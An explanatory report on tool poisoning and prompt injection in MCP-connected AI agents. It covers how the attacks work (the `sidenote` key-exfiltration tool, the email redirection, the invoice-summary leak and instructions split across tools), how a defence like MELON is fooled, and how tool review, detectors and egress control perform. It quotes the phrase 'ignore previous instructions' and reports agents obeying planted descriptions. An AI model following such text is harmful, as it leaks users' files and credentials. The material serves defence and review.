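# Prompt injection risk that remains after tool review, and the limits of egress control

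## How tool text reaches an agent and how data leaves it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a mail client, a database or a shell. It has to read text that other people wrote, including emails, web pages, documents and the descriptions that tool makers supply. Any of this text can contain instructions, and a language model cannot reliably tell its operator's instructions from ones a stranger planted. Since 2022, security specialists have called attacks that exploit this weakness "prompt injection". A common aim is exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it.

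Operators commonly use two controls against prompt injection. In tool review, people or software examine a tool's description, and where possible its code, before an agent may use it. Egress control is a set of rules, enforced outside the model, that limits the outbound network connections the agent and its programs may make. The rules are usually an allowlist, which permits only the destinations it lists. Both controls act on a path that begins when an agent requests a server's list of tools.

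### From the server's list to the model's context

Most agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard for connecting AI-driven services. The protocol's *Architecture overview* describes hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user works in, and it opens one client for each MCP server. A server is a program that offers tools. Some servers run on the user's machine. Others run on a third party's computer, and every call to one of those sends data to that third party.

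The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a list of tool definitions, all written by whoever runs the server. *Tools* (2026), a page of the Model Context Protocol specification dated 28 July 2026, gives a weather tool as its example. The definition has a machine name (`get_weather`), a display title, one sentence on what the tool does, and an input schema. The schema requires one text input, `location`, and describes it as a city or zip code. The term "tool description" covers the name, the explanatory text and the schema, because the model reads all of them.

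The list can change over time. It can also differ with the credentials that the client presents, so a reviewer who lists the tools under a different account from the agent's may see a different set. When the list does change, a server that supports change notices should send one to the clients that have subscribed, and they then ask for the list again. (Older walk-throughs show a handshake before the first listing. The July 2026 revision dropped it, as Model Context Protocol (2026) records in its list of changes, and each request now carries its own protocol version.)

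The host combines the tools from all its servers into one registry and sends it to the model with the user's request. According to OpenAI's guide *Function calling*, the tool definitions go in the system message, where the operator tells the model how to behave. Anthropic's published template has an opening sentence, followed by formatting instructions, the tool definitions, and then the operator's own system prompt. A sentence that a stranger typed into a description field therefore appears beside the operator's instructions, and in Anthropic's template it comes before them. Some hosts load rarely used definitions only when the model searches for them, so that text arrives later but is still written by the same people.

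Anthropic asks developers to say in a tool's description when the model should use the tool, and OpenAI asks for details on when and how to use it. Instructions are therefore ordinary in tool descriptions, which is partly why a planted one is hard to notice.

### How a call goes out

The model can respond to a request with a tool call instead of an answer. A call consists of the tool's name and a value for each argument, such as `get_weather` with "New York" as the location. The model only writes the call. The host works out which server owns the tool and has the client send that server a `tools/call` message. The server runs the tool and returns a result, usually text, which the host adds to the conversation. The model reads the result and then either answers the user or makes another call. This loop can repeat many times before the user sees anything.

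The model can use anything in its context when it writes the arguments for a tool call. A text argument can hold the name of a city or the contents of a file the agent just opened. The schema accepts both because it constrains only the form of a value, not its source. The result that the tool returns is also text from the server's operator, and it can carry instructions just as the tool's description can.

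The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before sending them, to avoid exfiltration, and that a person always be able to refuse a call. It uses "should" for both, so a host can omit them and still conform.

### Instructions from strangers

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent does something its user did not ask for. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives an example from recruitment. A company uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate with no access to the company's system can still attack it by hiding a line of text in a CV that tells the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

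In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned web developers against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes data supplied by an attacker as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database engine separately, so that it never runs the data. A language model has no such separation. It receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to prioritize its operator's instructions or by marking outside content as data, but David C doubts that anything will eliminate prompt injection.

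Tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection placed in a tool description. The agent-security company Invariant Labs introduced the term in its *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). Its researchers built an MCP server with a tool called `add`, which took two whole numbers and a text argument named `sidenote`. The tool's description began with a true statement that the tool adds two numbers. It then told the model to read two files first and copy their contents into `sidenote`, or else the tool would not work. One was a configuration file that typically stores credentials for other servers, and the other was the user's private SSH key, which gives access to remote machines. The description also told the model to talk to the user about the axioms of arithmetic without mentioning the files.

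The researchers connected this server to Cursor, a popular coding agent, and asked for an addition. The agent read the files and sent them. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the full input, and the key was not visible.

The code of that `add` function is harmless and just returns the sum of the two numbers. The instructions were all in the description, and Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the researchers, stressed in a separate post that the attack injected no code. If the server runs on someone else's computer, the data has leaked by the time the argument arrives. A server on the user's own machine would still have to send the data out, and Simon Willison's *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025) adds a line to the example that posts the `sidenote` to an outside address. Egress control might stop a local server from sending the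 data out, but it cannot recall data that has already reached a remote one.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected two servers to Cursor: a trusted one that could send email and the malicious one with the adding tool. This time the poisoned description stated that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address and the real recipient would be picked out later. The agent sent the user's mail to the attacker's address even when the user had named someone else. The attack worked without a call to the adding tool. Beurer-Kellner explains that most clients join all their tool descriptions into a single prompt. Text from one server can therefore change how the agent uses another server's tools, and a reviewer who looked only at the email tool would have found nothing wrong.

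Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", pointed out that the weakness affects any model that has tools and reads text an attacker can influence, whether or not it uses MCP. For example, even if the server that connects an agent to someone's WhatsApp account isn't malicious, an incoming message could contain instructions to forward the user's chats.

### Three conditions for data theft

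Two months later, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduced the problem to three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (text or images that an attacker controls), and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into fetching the data and sending it.

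The third capability, sending data out, is the broadest. It includes sending an email, making any web request (even to load an image), and showing the user a link that the user then clicks. A single tool can supply all three capabilities. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read issues that any stranger filed in a public code repository, read the owner's private repositories, and publish what it found there through a pull request.

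Each control addresses one of the three conditions. The first depends on what the operator lets the agent read. Tool review addresses the second, but only for untrusted content that comes with the tools, so it does nothing about a hostile email. Egress control addresses the third. Willison advised people who combine tools from different sources to avoid having all three conditions at once, because products sold as "guardrails" catch only most attacks and an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. In August 2026 he was still looking for productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm (Willison, 2026).

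### The invoice agent

On 30 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) published an account of tool poisoning in a finance department. The account shows the whole path in a setting where both controls were nominally in place.

A finance team builds an agent to help its analysts with vendor invoices. The agent has three tools: an MCP server holding the company's approved vendor list, an Outlook connector for correspondence, and a third-party "invoice enrichment" server that checks vendors' bank details against an outside database. The team's service owner reviews the third-party server and approves it for production. Nobody carries out a separate security review, and the server goes on the allowlist.

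Later, a developer pushes an update to the enrichment server. The tool's name and user-facing summary stay the same, but the description given to the model now includes an extra passage within what looks like formatting guidance. The passage instructs the agent to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them, and attach the summary to its enrichment call as an additional parameter, supposedly for fraud detection. MCP passes the new text along automatically, and it takes effect at once if the configuration does not require re-approval when a description changes. The NSA reports more generally that a server an organisation already trusts can often change what it does without anyone having to approve the change.

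Then an analyst asks the agent a routine question about a supplier. The agent follows the description and collects the invoices, which it can do because its database query runs with the analyst's permissions. It sends the summary to the enrichment server inside an otherwise normal call. The server replies that the bank details are valid, but also logs the summary to an address the attacker controls. The analyst sees nothing wrong with the answer, and under default settings there may be no alert.

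All three of Willison's conditions are met here: the invoices are the private data, the altered description is the untrusted content, and the enrichment call is the means of communication. No single step looks wrong, because the agent used an approved tool, read records the analyst was entitled to read, and contacted a server on the allowlist.

The approval failed because it applied to an earlier version of the description. Microsoft emphasizes that there was no security review, and a stricter reviewer might have asked who maintained the server or required pinning, which means recording the approved version and refusing any other until someone has reviewed it. But nothing in the account suggests that the original description was hostile, and a specialist reading it on the day of approval would quite possibly have approved it too.

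The allowlist worked as designed. The agent made only one outbound connection during the theft, to a permitted server. The transfer to the attacker happened on the third party's systems, where the finance team's network rules don't apply.

Microsoft presents this as an attack pattern and names no affected organisation. It credits Invariant Labs with first disclosing the techniques and reports that they appeared in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents, but gives no numbers. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, also treated the invoice story as an illustration rather than a report on a particular victim. The story is good evidence of how the parts of the attack fit together, but it doesn't show how often a current model would follow such a description.

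### What each control promises

Tool review lowers the chance that an operator admits hostile text but cannot eliminate it, because a reviewer judges only the text and code available at the time and may misjudge them. The NSA advises organisations that audit code to apply their most stringent review profile to MCP servers, which lowers that chance further. David C's warning that prompt injection will remain a residual risk still applies to any hostile text that passes review.

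Egress control limits where data can go, even when the model has been completely deceived. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says the aim for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, is to allow connections only to approved servers, so that a misled agent cannot send files to an attacker's machine. The limit applies only to programs that the operator has put behind it. According to Anthropic, the list of allowed domains in Claude Code's current sandbox governs shell commands, but local MCP servers run outside the sandbox unless the operator encloses the whole process in a container or something similar. Restricting destinations also does not restrict what is sent, so if the enrichment server is allowed to receive a supplier's bank details, it can receive thirty unpaid invoices as well.

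## Reviewing a tool's text before approval

The finance team in Microsoft's invoice story approved its enrichment server without a security review. A review would have meant reading everything the server sends to the model as text an attacker might have written. Microsoft's *MCP03*, a guide to tool poisoning for Azure customers, covers part of this work. It recommends inspecting tool descriptions with a model's help, keeping a register of approved tools and pinning their versions. Published attacks show what else a reviewer should look for.

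### The steps of a review

1. Establish who publishes the tool. Anyone can put a server on a public MCP marketplace, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-ITP*, point out that MCP has no unified process for vetting them. The reviewer should identify the person or company behind the server, confirm that the download or web address is really theirs, and find out who can push updates.

2. Get the full text that the model will see. The summary on a marketplace page or in a settings menu is not enough. The reviewer should connect with the agent's own credentials, because a server can offer different tools to different accounts, then send a `tools/list` request and save the raw response.

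3. Read every field. An attacker can use the parameter names and the notes in the schema as well as the main text. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, built a test tool for logging activity with a parameter called `userpromptleadingtotoolcall`. That name is enough to make a model supply what the user typed.

4. Expose invisible characters. Microsoft warns that attackers can hide instructions with unusual characters or with Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. Some characters have no visible shape at all, and a model may read them where a person sees a blank. A short script can list every character outside the ordinary range for the description's language. The reviewer should decode anything encoded and ask why it is there.

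5. Look for requests for data the task does not need. Adding two numbers does not require a file. Microsoft's example is a document summariser whose description tells the model to extract email addresses and send them to an outside address. Another of Huang and colleagues' test tools, which supposedly checked an account balance, told the model to print a link with the account number inside the web address, so that a click would deliver the number to the attacker.

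6. Look for references to other tools. The logging tool claimed priority over every other server and said it had to run before any of their tools. Li and colleagues study the quieter kind seen in Invariant Labs' email experiment, in which the poisoned tool itself never runs. References between tools on the same server are often honest (one tool may need an identifier that another looks up). Instructions about someone else's tools need a very good explanation.

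7. Run a scanner. Some scanners match known patterns, and others ask a language model for a verdict. A model used this way should have no tools or private data of its own, so that a description that misleads it can gain nothing more than a false pass. The reviewer should read the reasons it gives as well as the verdict.

8. Record the decision. Microsoft advises keeping a register of approved servers, versions and changes, and suggests checksums, short codes that change if the text does. It also warns against installing whatever version carries the label "latest". The record should include the saved text, the account used to fetch it, the scanner's version, and who approved the tool and why.

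These steps cover only the text. Whether the description is true is a separate question, and answering it requires the code.

### What clients show at approval

Many users do none of this and approve a tool based on whatever their client displays. In November 2025 Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP clients: Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor, Cline, Continue, Gemini CLI and Langflow. They connected each one to a malicious server on their own machine, made an innocent request, such as to add two numbers, and recorded what the client did and displayed.

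Five of the seven clients registered tools without checking their descriptions. The other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, ran partial checks. Only Cline showed every parameter and value clearly. Cursor and Langflow hid them, cut them off or required a lot of scrolling, and the remaining four showed some of them.

One of the test tools was a close copy of Invariant Labs' adding tool, with the same `sidenote` parameter. Cursor read two sensitive files and passed on their contents, while the user saw only a request to add numbers. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue blocked the attack, but Huang and colleagues attribute this to refusals by the underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the same clients might do worse with a different model.

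Those versions are now a year old. An operator can check a current client by registering a harmless tool with a very long description and an extra parameter, then seeing how much of the description and whether the parameter appears on the approval screen. Even a complete display helps only if someone reads it, and Huang and colleagues warn that people who face many approval prompts start approving them in batches.

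### Human readers, classifiers and model judges

A human reviewer knows what the organisation's work requires and can telephone the publisher, but people are worse at judging a description by its wording. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) asked participants to rank six descriptions, one genuine and five from different attacks, from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). The two crudest attacks, which used an "IMPORTANT" tag or phrases like "always select this tool", had average ranks of 2.57 and 2.68. If participants had always ranked those two as the most suspicious, their combined average would have been 1.5. Descriptions that a model had tailored to look natural averaged 4.00, and genuine ones averaged 4.03.

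The tailored descriptions in this study were meant to make an agent choose the attacker's tool over an honest rival. They contained no instructions to send anyone's files. The result therefore shows that people can't recognise a malicious tool from a well-written description that only promotes it, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would notice a description that requests a private key.

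A trained classifier is a small model that learns from labelled examples to sort new text into categories. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) reports good results on malicious tool descriptions with BERT (a small language model) and a support vector classifier (an older statistical method). No single feature marked a description as malicious, and the classification depended on the whole description, which is a reason to prefer a classifier to a list of forbidden words. Classifiers run quickly and need little compute, but someone has to supply the examples, and an attack unlike any of them may get through.

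A language-model judge can follow a written checklist and explain its verdict, but how much it catches depends heavily on how the operator sets it up. Li and colleagues tested two published detection methods on poisoned tool descriptions written by hand, using OpenAI's o1-mini as the judge for both. One method flagged 17% of the descriptions and the other flagged 77%. When Li and colleagues used an automated process to tailor the descriptions, the figures fell to 1% and 31%. With Qwen3-14b as the judge, the two methods flagged 0.3% and 22% of the tailored descriptions, so the choice of method mattered more here than the choice of model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that stronger judges catch more.

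Model judges also cost more. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 41 papers on defences and finds that 18 of the methods rely heavily on an additional language model, which adds delay and expense. The expense matters for a filter that screens every message an agent reads. It matters much less in a tool review, which an operator runs once for each version, so there is little reason to choose a cheaper judge.

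Dai and colleagues also ran five detectors over the attack descriptions, and the table shows the share that each one flagged. The first three detectors combine several techniques, including keyword matching, and the last two prompt a language model.

| Detector | "IMPORTANT" tag | Overt "always select" wording | Tailored wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Scanner | 100% | 2.1% | 0% |
| MCP-Shield | 100% | 0% | 0% |
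| MCP-Guard | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GAPMA-D | 4.3% | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| LLM Detector | 90.1% | 85.3% | 0% |

The first three always caught the tag but almost nothing else. LLM Detector also caught most of the overt wording, which any attentive person could have found. Using both kinds makes sense because they take few resources to run and miss different things, but neither kind found the tailored text.

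### Why a clean result is no guarantee

The fix for SQL injection is an example of a real guarantee. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, and a badly written program pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. An attacker can type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, followed by text that the database runs as part of the command. A parameterised query prevents this by putting a placeholder where the name should go and sending the name separately. The database works out the structure of the command without looking at the name, so it treats whatever the attacker types as a name.

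A reviewer can verify this repair by reading the program. If every query uses parameters, no input can turn into a command, so the reviewer doesn't have to imagine what attackers might type. The repair spread slowly. David C recounts that people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, that attacks peaked around 2010, and that better defaults made them rare on websites only after a decade of data leaks.

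Prompts have no equivalent of the SQL placeholder, because English lacks the formal grammar that lets a program determine exactly which characters in a SQL query are commands. An instruction in English can take the form of a fact, a policy or a polite suggestion. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can rephrase them in endless ways. He also tells buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

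Tool descriptions would be a hard case even if models could separate instructions from data. The agent has to follow a tool's description to use the tool, so an operator could not simply mark the text as data and tell the model to obey none of it.

The same sentence can also be harmless in one setting and an attack in another. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe a short note that got past a commercial detector. It said that, under a new company policy, anyone who rescheduled a meeting had to log the change by deleting a particular temporary file. In a company with that policy, the note would be a routine reminder. A detector given only the note cannot determine whether the policy exists, and Nasr and colleagues argue that flagging such text would cause many more false alarms on genuine messages.

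In the extreme case, a malicious tool's text contains no sign of the attack. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes tests on malicious tools whose descriptions, code annotations and outputs were indistinguishable from those of a benign original. Scanners and model judges had F1 scores of at most 0.051 out of 1, where F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Better review of the text would not have helped, because the harm was in what the tools did.

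A model that reviews hostile text is vulnerable to it, as is the agent it protects. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated this on MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a request to summarise, and MELON raises an alarm if the agent makes any of the same tool calls both times. Attacks that ignored this design succeeded 76% of the time. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked and added a sentence asking for different behaviour during a summary. Someone writing a tool description can similarly target the reviewer as well as the agent.

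### Detectors against attackers who adapt

Developers often test detectors on a fixed collection of known attacks and report the attack success rate, the share of attempted injections that achieve the attacker's goal. A low rate is poor evidence of how a detector will perform against adaptive attacks, which someone designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence, for example by seeing what failed and trying something else.

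In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported adaptive attacks on twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get round a model's rules). In their original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The researchers used four methods: calculating changes to the text from a model's internal gradients, training an attacking model by reinforcement learning, having a model repeatedly mutate the most promising attacks, and holding a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence they chose the method they thought most likely to work and gave it a large amount of computation, because they wanted to know whether a successful attack existed, not how much effort it would take to find one.

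Four of the defences were detectors that screen text for injections. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers based on BERT, and Google's Model Armor is proprietary. The automated search received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Human participants produced 123 successful injections even under the strictest setting. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks.

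Attackers can get injections past a detector without seeing its confidence score, which real attackers may rarely see. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker that learned only whether an injection had succeeded and did not know which defence was in place. It had six rounds to improve each injection with the help of a language model. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every attack in the standard fixed set but let 28% of the adaptive ones succeed. With Protect AI's detector, the attack success rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. When the agent ran Gemini 2.5 Flash instead, the rate with PIGuard rose only from zero to 4.6%, so how much a detector's misses matter depends heavily on the agent's model.

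A low attack success rate can even have nothing to do with the detector. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any product tested on that model would have looked excellent. A buyer should ask a vendor for the attack success rate both with and without the product.

Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user left to outside text. When the user had specified the action and all its details, adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini got past PIGuard 17% of the time. When the user had asked the agent to do whatever some document said, such as everything on a to-do list, the attacks succeeded 54% of the time. An injection there can pass for an ordinary entry on the list. Tool descriptions are similar, because an agent normally uses them to determine what to do.

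Both studies concern injections in the material an agent reads as it works, so their percentages do not carry over directly to tool review. But the tests on tailored descriptions by Li and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues support the same conclusion. Tool review also gives the attacker an advantage. David C recommends watching for failed calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right. But an attacker can download a public scanner and test descriptions against it in private, and the operator sees only the version that passed.

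### The case for running a detector anyway

Many attackers will not go to this trouble. Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, which makes them a useful but limited part of a defence.

The best figures for this view come from *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). DataFilter is a small model trained to delete injected instructions from outside text before the agent reads it. It also reads the user's request, which helps it keep legitimate commands, such as the items in an email titled "TODOs for the week". Averaged over several benchmarks, it cut the success rate of common attacks from over 40% to about 2%, and reduced the agent's usefulness by only about 1%. Wang, Chen and colleagues did not test attacks that use automated optimisation, reasoning that these are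 harder to mount against commercial models. When Ma and colleagues later tried adaptive attacks on DataFilter with GPT-4o-mini, 33% succeeded, compared with 13% of fixed attacks.

A detector still helps against adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded 52% of the time against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, and PIGuard roughly halved that rate. However, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector removed so much legitimate content that the agents' success at ordinary tasks fell by a quarter to a half. During tool review, a false alarm makes someone recheck a description but doesn't interrupt an agent's work, so an operator can use a stricter setting there than in a live filter.

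None of the four filters that Ma and colleagues tested kept attack success rates near zero on GPT-4o-mini against adaptive attacks. Some defences that restrict what the agent may do held up better. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) also reports robustness against adaptive attackers. It generates a new description from the tool's code rather than detecting poisoned text, so the publisher's wording never reaches the model. This is a promising way to deal with poisoned text when the operator has the code, but whoever runs a remote server may not provide it. If the code is harmful, someone would still need to read the faithful description and reject the tool.

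### What a flag or a pass is worth

Poisoned tools are presumably rare, so most of the tools a scanner flags may be harmless. Suppose that 10 tools out of 10,000 are poisoned, and that a scanner catches 95% of poisoned tools and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. On average it will flag 9.5 poisoned tools and about 100 harmless ones. At ten minutes each, checking all 109 or so flags would take about 18 hours, and a reviewer who has just dismissed thirty false alarms may check the next flag less carefully.

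False alarms are a problem in practice too. *MalTool* (2026) ran several scanners over real-world tools presumed benign. Two of the researchers then read the code and descriptions of 200 tools, chosen at random from those a combined scanner had flagged, and found no explicitly malicious behaviour in any. At the rates in the illustration, about 17 of the 200 would have been poisoned.

In this example, a pass lowers the chance that a tool is poisoned from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000, because the scanner misses an average of only 0.5 poisoned tools. But that depends on the 95% detection rate, which a vendor would normally have measured on known attacks. Suppose all ten attackers tailor their descriptions and the scanner catches 4.3% of them, the highest rate that any detector achieved on tailored text in Dai and colleagues' tests. It would then miss an average of between nine and ten of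 the ten poisoned tools and still raise 100 false alarms. A tool that passed would be almost as likely to be poisoned as it was before the scan.

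## Descriptions that are ambiguous, incomplete or untrue

A reviewer can find no planted instruction in a tool description and still be unable to decide whether to approve the tool. The description may be too vague to rule anything out, or it may omit or misstate what the tool does. The model has less information than the reviewer, because it sees only the descriptions, not the code, when it chooses tools.

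### When the text and the code disagree

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, give the problem a formal definition. They treat a tool as a pair (D, C), where D is the description that the model sees and C is the code. Φ (phi) stands for the tool's function, and Ψ (psi) for its effects on its surroundings, such as files it changes or data it sends elsewhere. Each has a claimed version, which comes from the description, and an actual version, which comes from the code. A tool has description-code inconsistency if

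Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual) or Ψ(actual) ⊈ Ψ(claimed)

where ⊈ means "is not contained in". In words, there is an inconsistency if the tool's function differs from what its publisher claims, or if running the tool has a side effect that the description omits. The function has to match exactly, so claiming too much counts as a mismatch. For side effects only omissions count, and a publisher may warn of an effect that never happens.

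Shi, Zhang and colleagues divide mismatches into seven subtypes and illustrate each with a tool for searching files. The first four concern the tool's function and the last three its side effects.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Search local files by name." | Searches cloud storage as well |
| Overclaimed functionality | "Search local and cloud files by name." | Searches local files only |
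| Misclaimed functionality | "Search local files by name." | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files." | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name." | Indexes the whole disk first |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name." | First gives every user full access to the folder |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name." | Uploads the search term to a remote server |

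Data leakage is not the only risk, because a description that promises a safeguard the tool lacks can also be dangerous. One real tool places orders on a financial exchange. Its publisher promised a confirmation prompt requiring the user's explicit approval, but the code submits orders without one, so an operator who relied on the prompt would have had no check on those orders.

### How DCIChecker compares them

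Shi, Zhang and colleagues built a detector called DCIChecker, which first pairs each tool description with the right code. It finds where a Python program registers its tools and copies their descriptions. From each tool's main function, it follows calls into the project's own helper functions, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests, and includes their destinations when the code gives a fixed address. Three levels are usually enough, since about 85% of the tools they traced needed no more than two. Harmful code in an external library could still escape the comparison between description and code.

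DCIChecker then uses two separate prompts to have a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge whether the description and code in each pair are consistent and whether they are inconsistent. The model must give reasons for both answers and a subtype for any mismatch. If the two answers differ, DCIChecker sends the model both sets of reasons in a third prompt to get a final decision.

Asking about both consistency and inconsistency matters because models tend to go along with the way a question is framed. Shi, Zhang and colleagues checked 400 real tools by hand. Asking only about consistency found 47% of the true mismatches, while asking only about inconsistency found all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. The full procedure found 97%, with 4% of its alarms false, and needed the third prompt for 38% of the tools. Anyone who uses a model as a judge in tool review can easily copy this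 method.

The 97% figure is probably too high for ordinary use. DCIChecker had passed half of the 400 tools and flagged the other half, but in the full collection it passed about eight tools for every one it flagged. Five of the 200 passes were wrong. At that rate, DCIChecker would have correctly flagged about 1,830 mismatches in the full collection and missed about 380, so it would have found roughly 83% of all mismatches. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five errors.

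DCIChecker did worst on ambiguous descriptions, which make few specific claims that the model could contradict. In a test on tools that the researchers had altered to create mismatches, it caught 26 of the 40 ambiguous examples and at least 38 of the 40 examples of every other subtype.

### Why a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack

Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and found mismatches in 1,907, or 9.93%. Excluding the 2,170 tools that had no description to compare, the share was 11.2%. Just over a third of the servers had at least one mismatched tool. Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35% of cases, and the three kinds of undeclared side effect together made up 25%.

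Most of these faults can arise without malice. Developers change the code without updating the description, or they describe features they hope to add. Python developers can also let the MCP toolkit reuse a function's internal comment as its description, so the model may get a note written for colleagues. One tool described as giving weather forecasts actually looks up exchange rates, which looks more like a copying error than deliberate deception. About 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches, and Shi, Zhang and colleagues suggest that shared templates and habits spread the same faults across a server's tools.

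*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a "code-first, description-last" habit among developers. Across 10,831 servers, it reports 3,449 cases in which the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, 1,137 with unclear boundaries, 931 with undeclared behaviour and 773 with side effects the description omitted. The counts are approximate because a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, identified the problems, but they point to widespread carelessness.

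Because honest mismatches are so common, a mismatch is weak evidence of malicious intent. Suppose again that 10 tools out of 10,000 are poisoned. Even if all 10 have a mismatch, about 1,120 honest tools will too, at the 11.2% rate. Finding a mismatch then raises the chance that a tool is poisoned from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 110. This helps attackers because their wording can pass as poor documentation.

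A reviewer often doesn't need to know the motive. Shi, Zhang and colleagues found a tool that is described as only echoing a message but adds a secret key from the server's settings to its reply. Another is described as converting PDF files to text locally but uploads them to an outside service. Both expose private data whether or not anyone meant them to, and an operator should refuse them until the publisher fixes them.

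A match doesn't make a tool acceptable either. If a publisher states that a tool uploads every document it opens, and it does, DCIChecker reports no mismatch. A pass from an ordinary scanner also doesn't show that a description is true. Of the 197 mismatches that Shi, Zhang and colleagues confirmed, the scanner Agent Scan flagged 50 and MCP-Shield flagged 21.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

Suppose the invoice enrichment server's description includes the sentence "Include relevant context for better results", and its schema has a free-text argument called `context`. A harmless interpretation is that the agent should add the supplier's country when two suppliers share a name. But if the agent has just opened thirty unpaid invoices from the supplier, a harmful interpretation is that it should send them all, since they are relevant too.

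An honest publisher might have written that sentence with the country in mind, and an attacker might have written it in the hope of getting the invoices. Reading the code may not help, because it accepts whatever text arrives in either case. The reviewer should ask for a description that permits only the harmless reading, for example:

> Send only `vendor_name`, `country` and `iban`. Do not send invoices, messages or other text from the conversation. Example Data Ltd receives these fields, shares them with nobody else and deletes them within 24 hours.

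The new text lists the fields, the recipient and the retention period, which a reviewer can verify to different degrees. The fields are the easiest to enforce. The publisher should remove `context` from the schema, forbid additional fields, limit `country` to a two-letter code and limit `iban` to 34 characters, the maximum length of an international bank account number. Software outside the model can then refuse any call that does not fit the schema. The vendor's name has to remain free text, but limiting it to 100 characters would prevent a call from including the contents of thirty invoices. A password would still fit.

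It is harder to check who receives the data. If the server runs on the operator's own machine, a reviewer can read its code and watch its connections. If it runs elsewhere, the reviewer can confirm only the first address that receives the data. Reviewers usually have to rely on the publisher's word about retention, so a contract should specify the retention terms.

Few descriptions approach this standard. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) sorts the text of 1,856 tools into four levels: empty, basic function only, operational constraints, and security guidance such as access limits. About 65% of tool descriptions gave only the basic function, and 7% included security guidance. Parameter descriptions often had constraints, but under 2% had security guidance. An operator who demanded a full rewrite of every description would approve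 almost nothing, so it makes sense to start with tools that accept free text and send it to someone else.

Publishers have a reason to cooperate. When Wang, Li and colleagues gave a model several servers that did the same job, it chose the one whose description met the researchers' quality standard 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. An attacker may also agree to a rewrite, then restore the old wording in a later update. But if a publisher won't say who receives the data, the operator has sufficient grounds to reject the tool.

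### Instructions divided among several tools

An attacker can also spread an instruction over several descriptions so that each looks harmless. Suppose one tool's description tells the agent to keep a summary of every document it opens in a field called `notes`, for continuity. The description of a second tool, on another server, tells the agent to include the contents of `notes` with each call, for diagnostics. Together, these descriptions lead the agent to send summaries of the user's documents to the second tool's publisher. A reviewer who approved the tools months apart could easily miss the connection.

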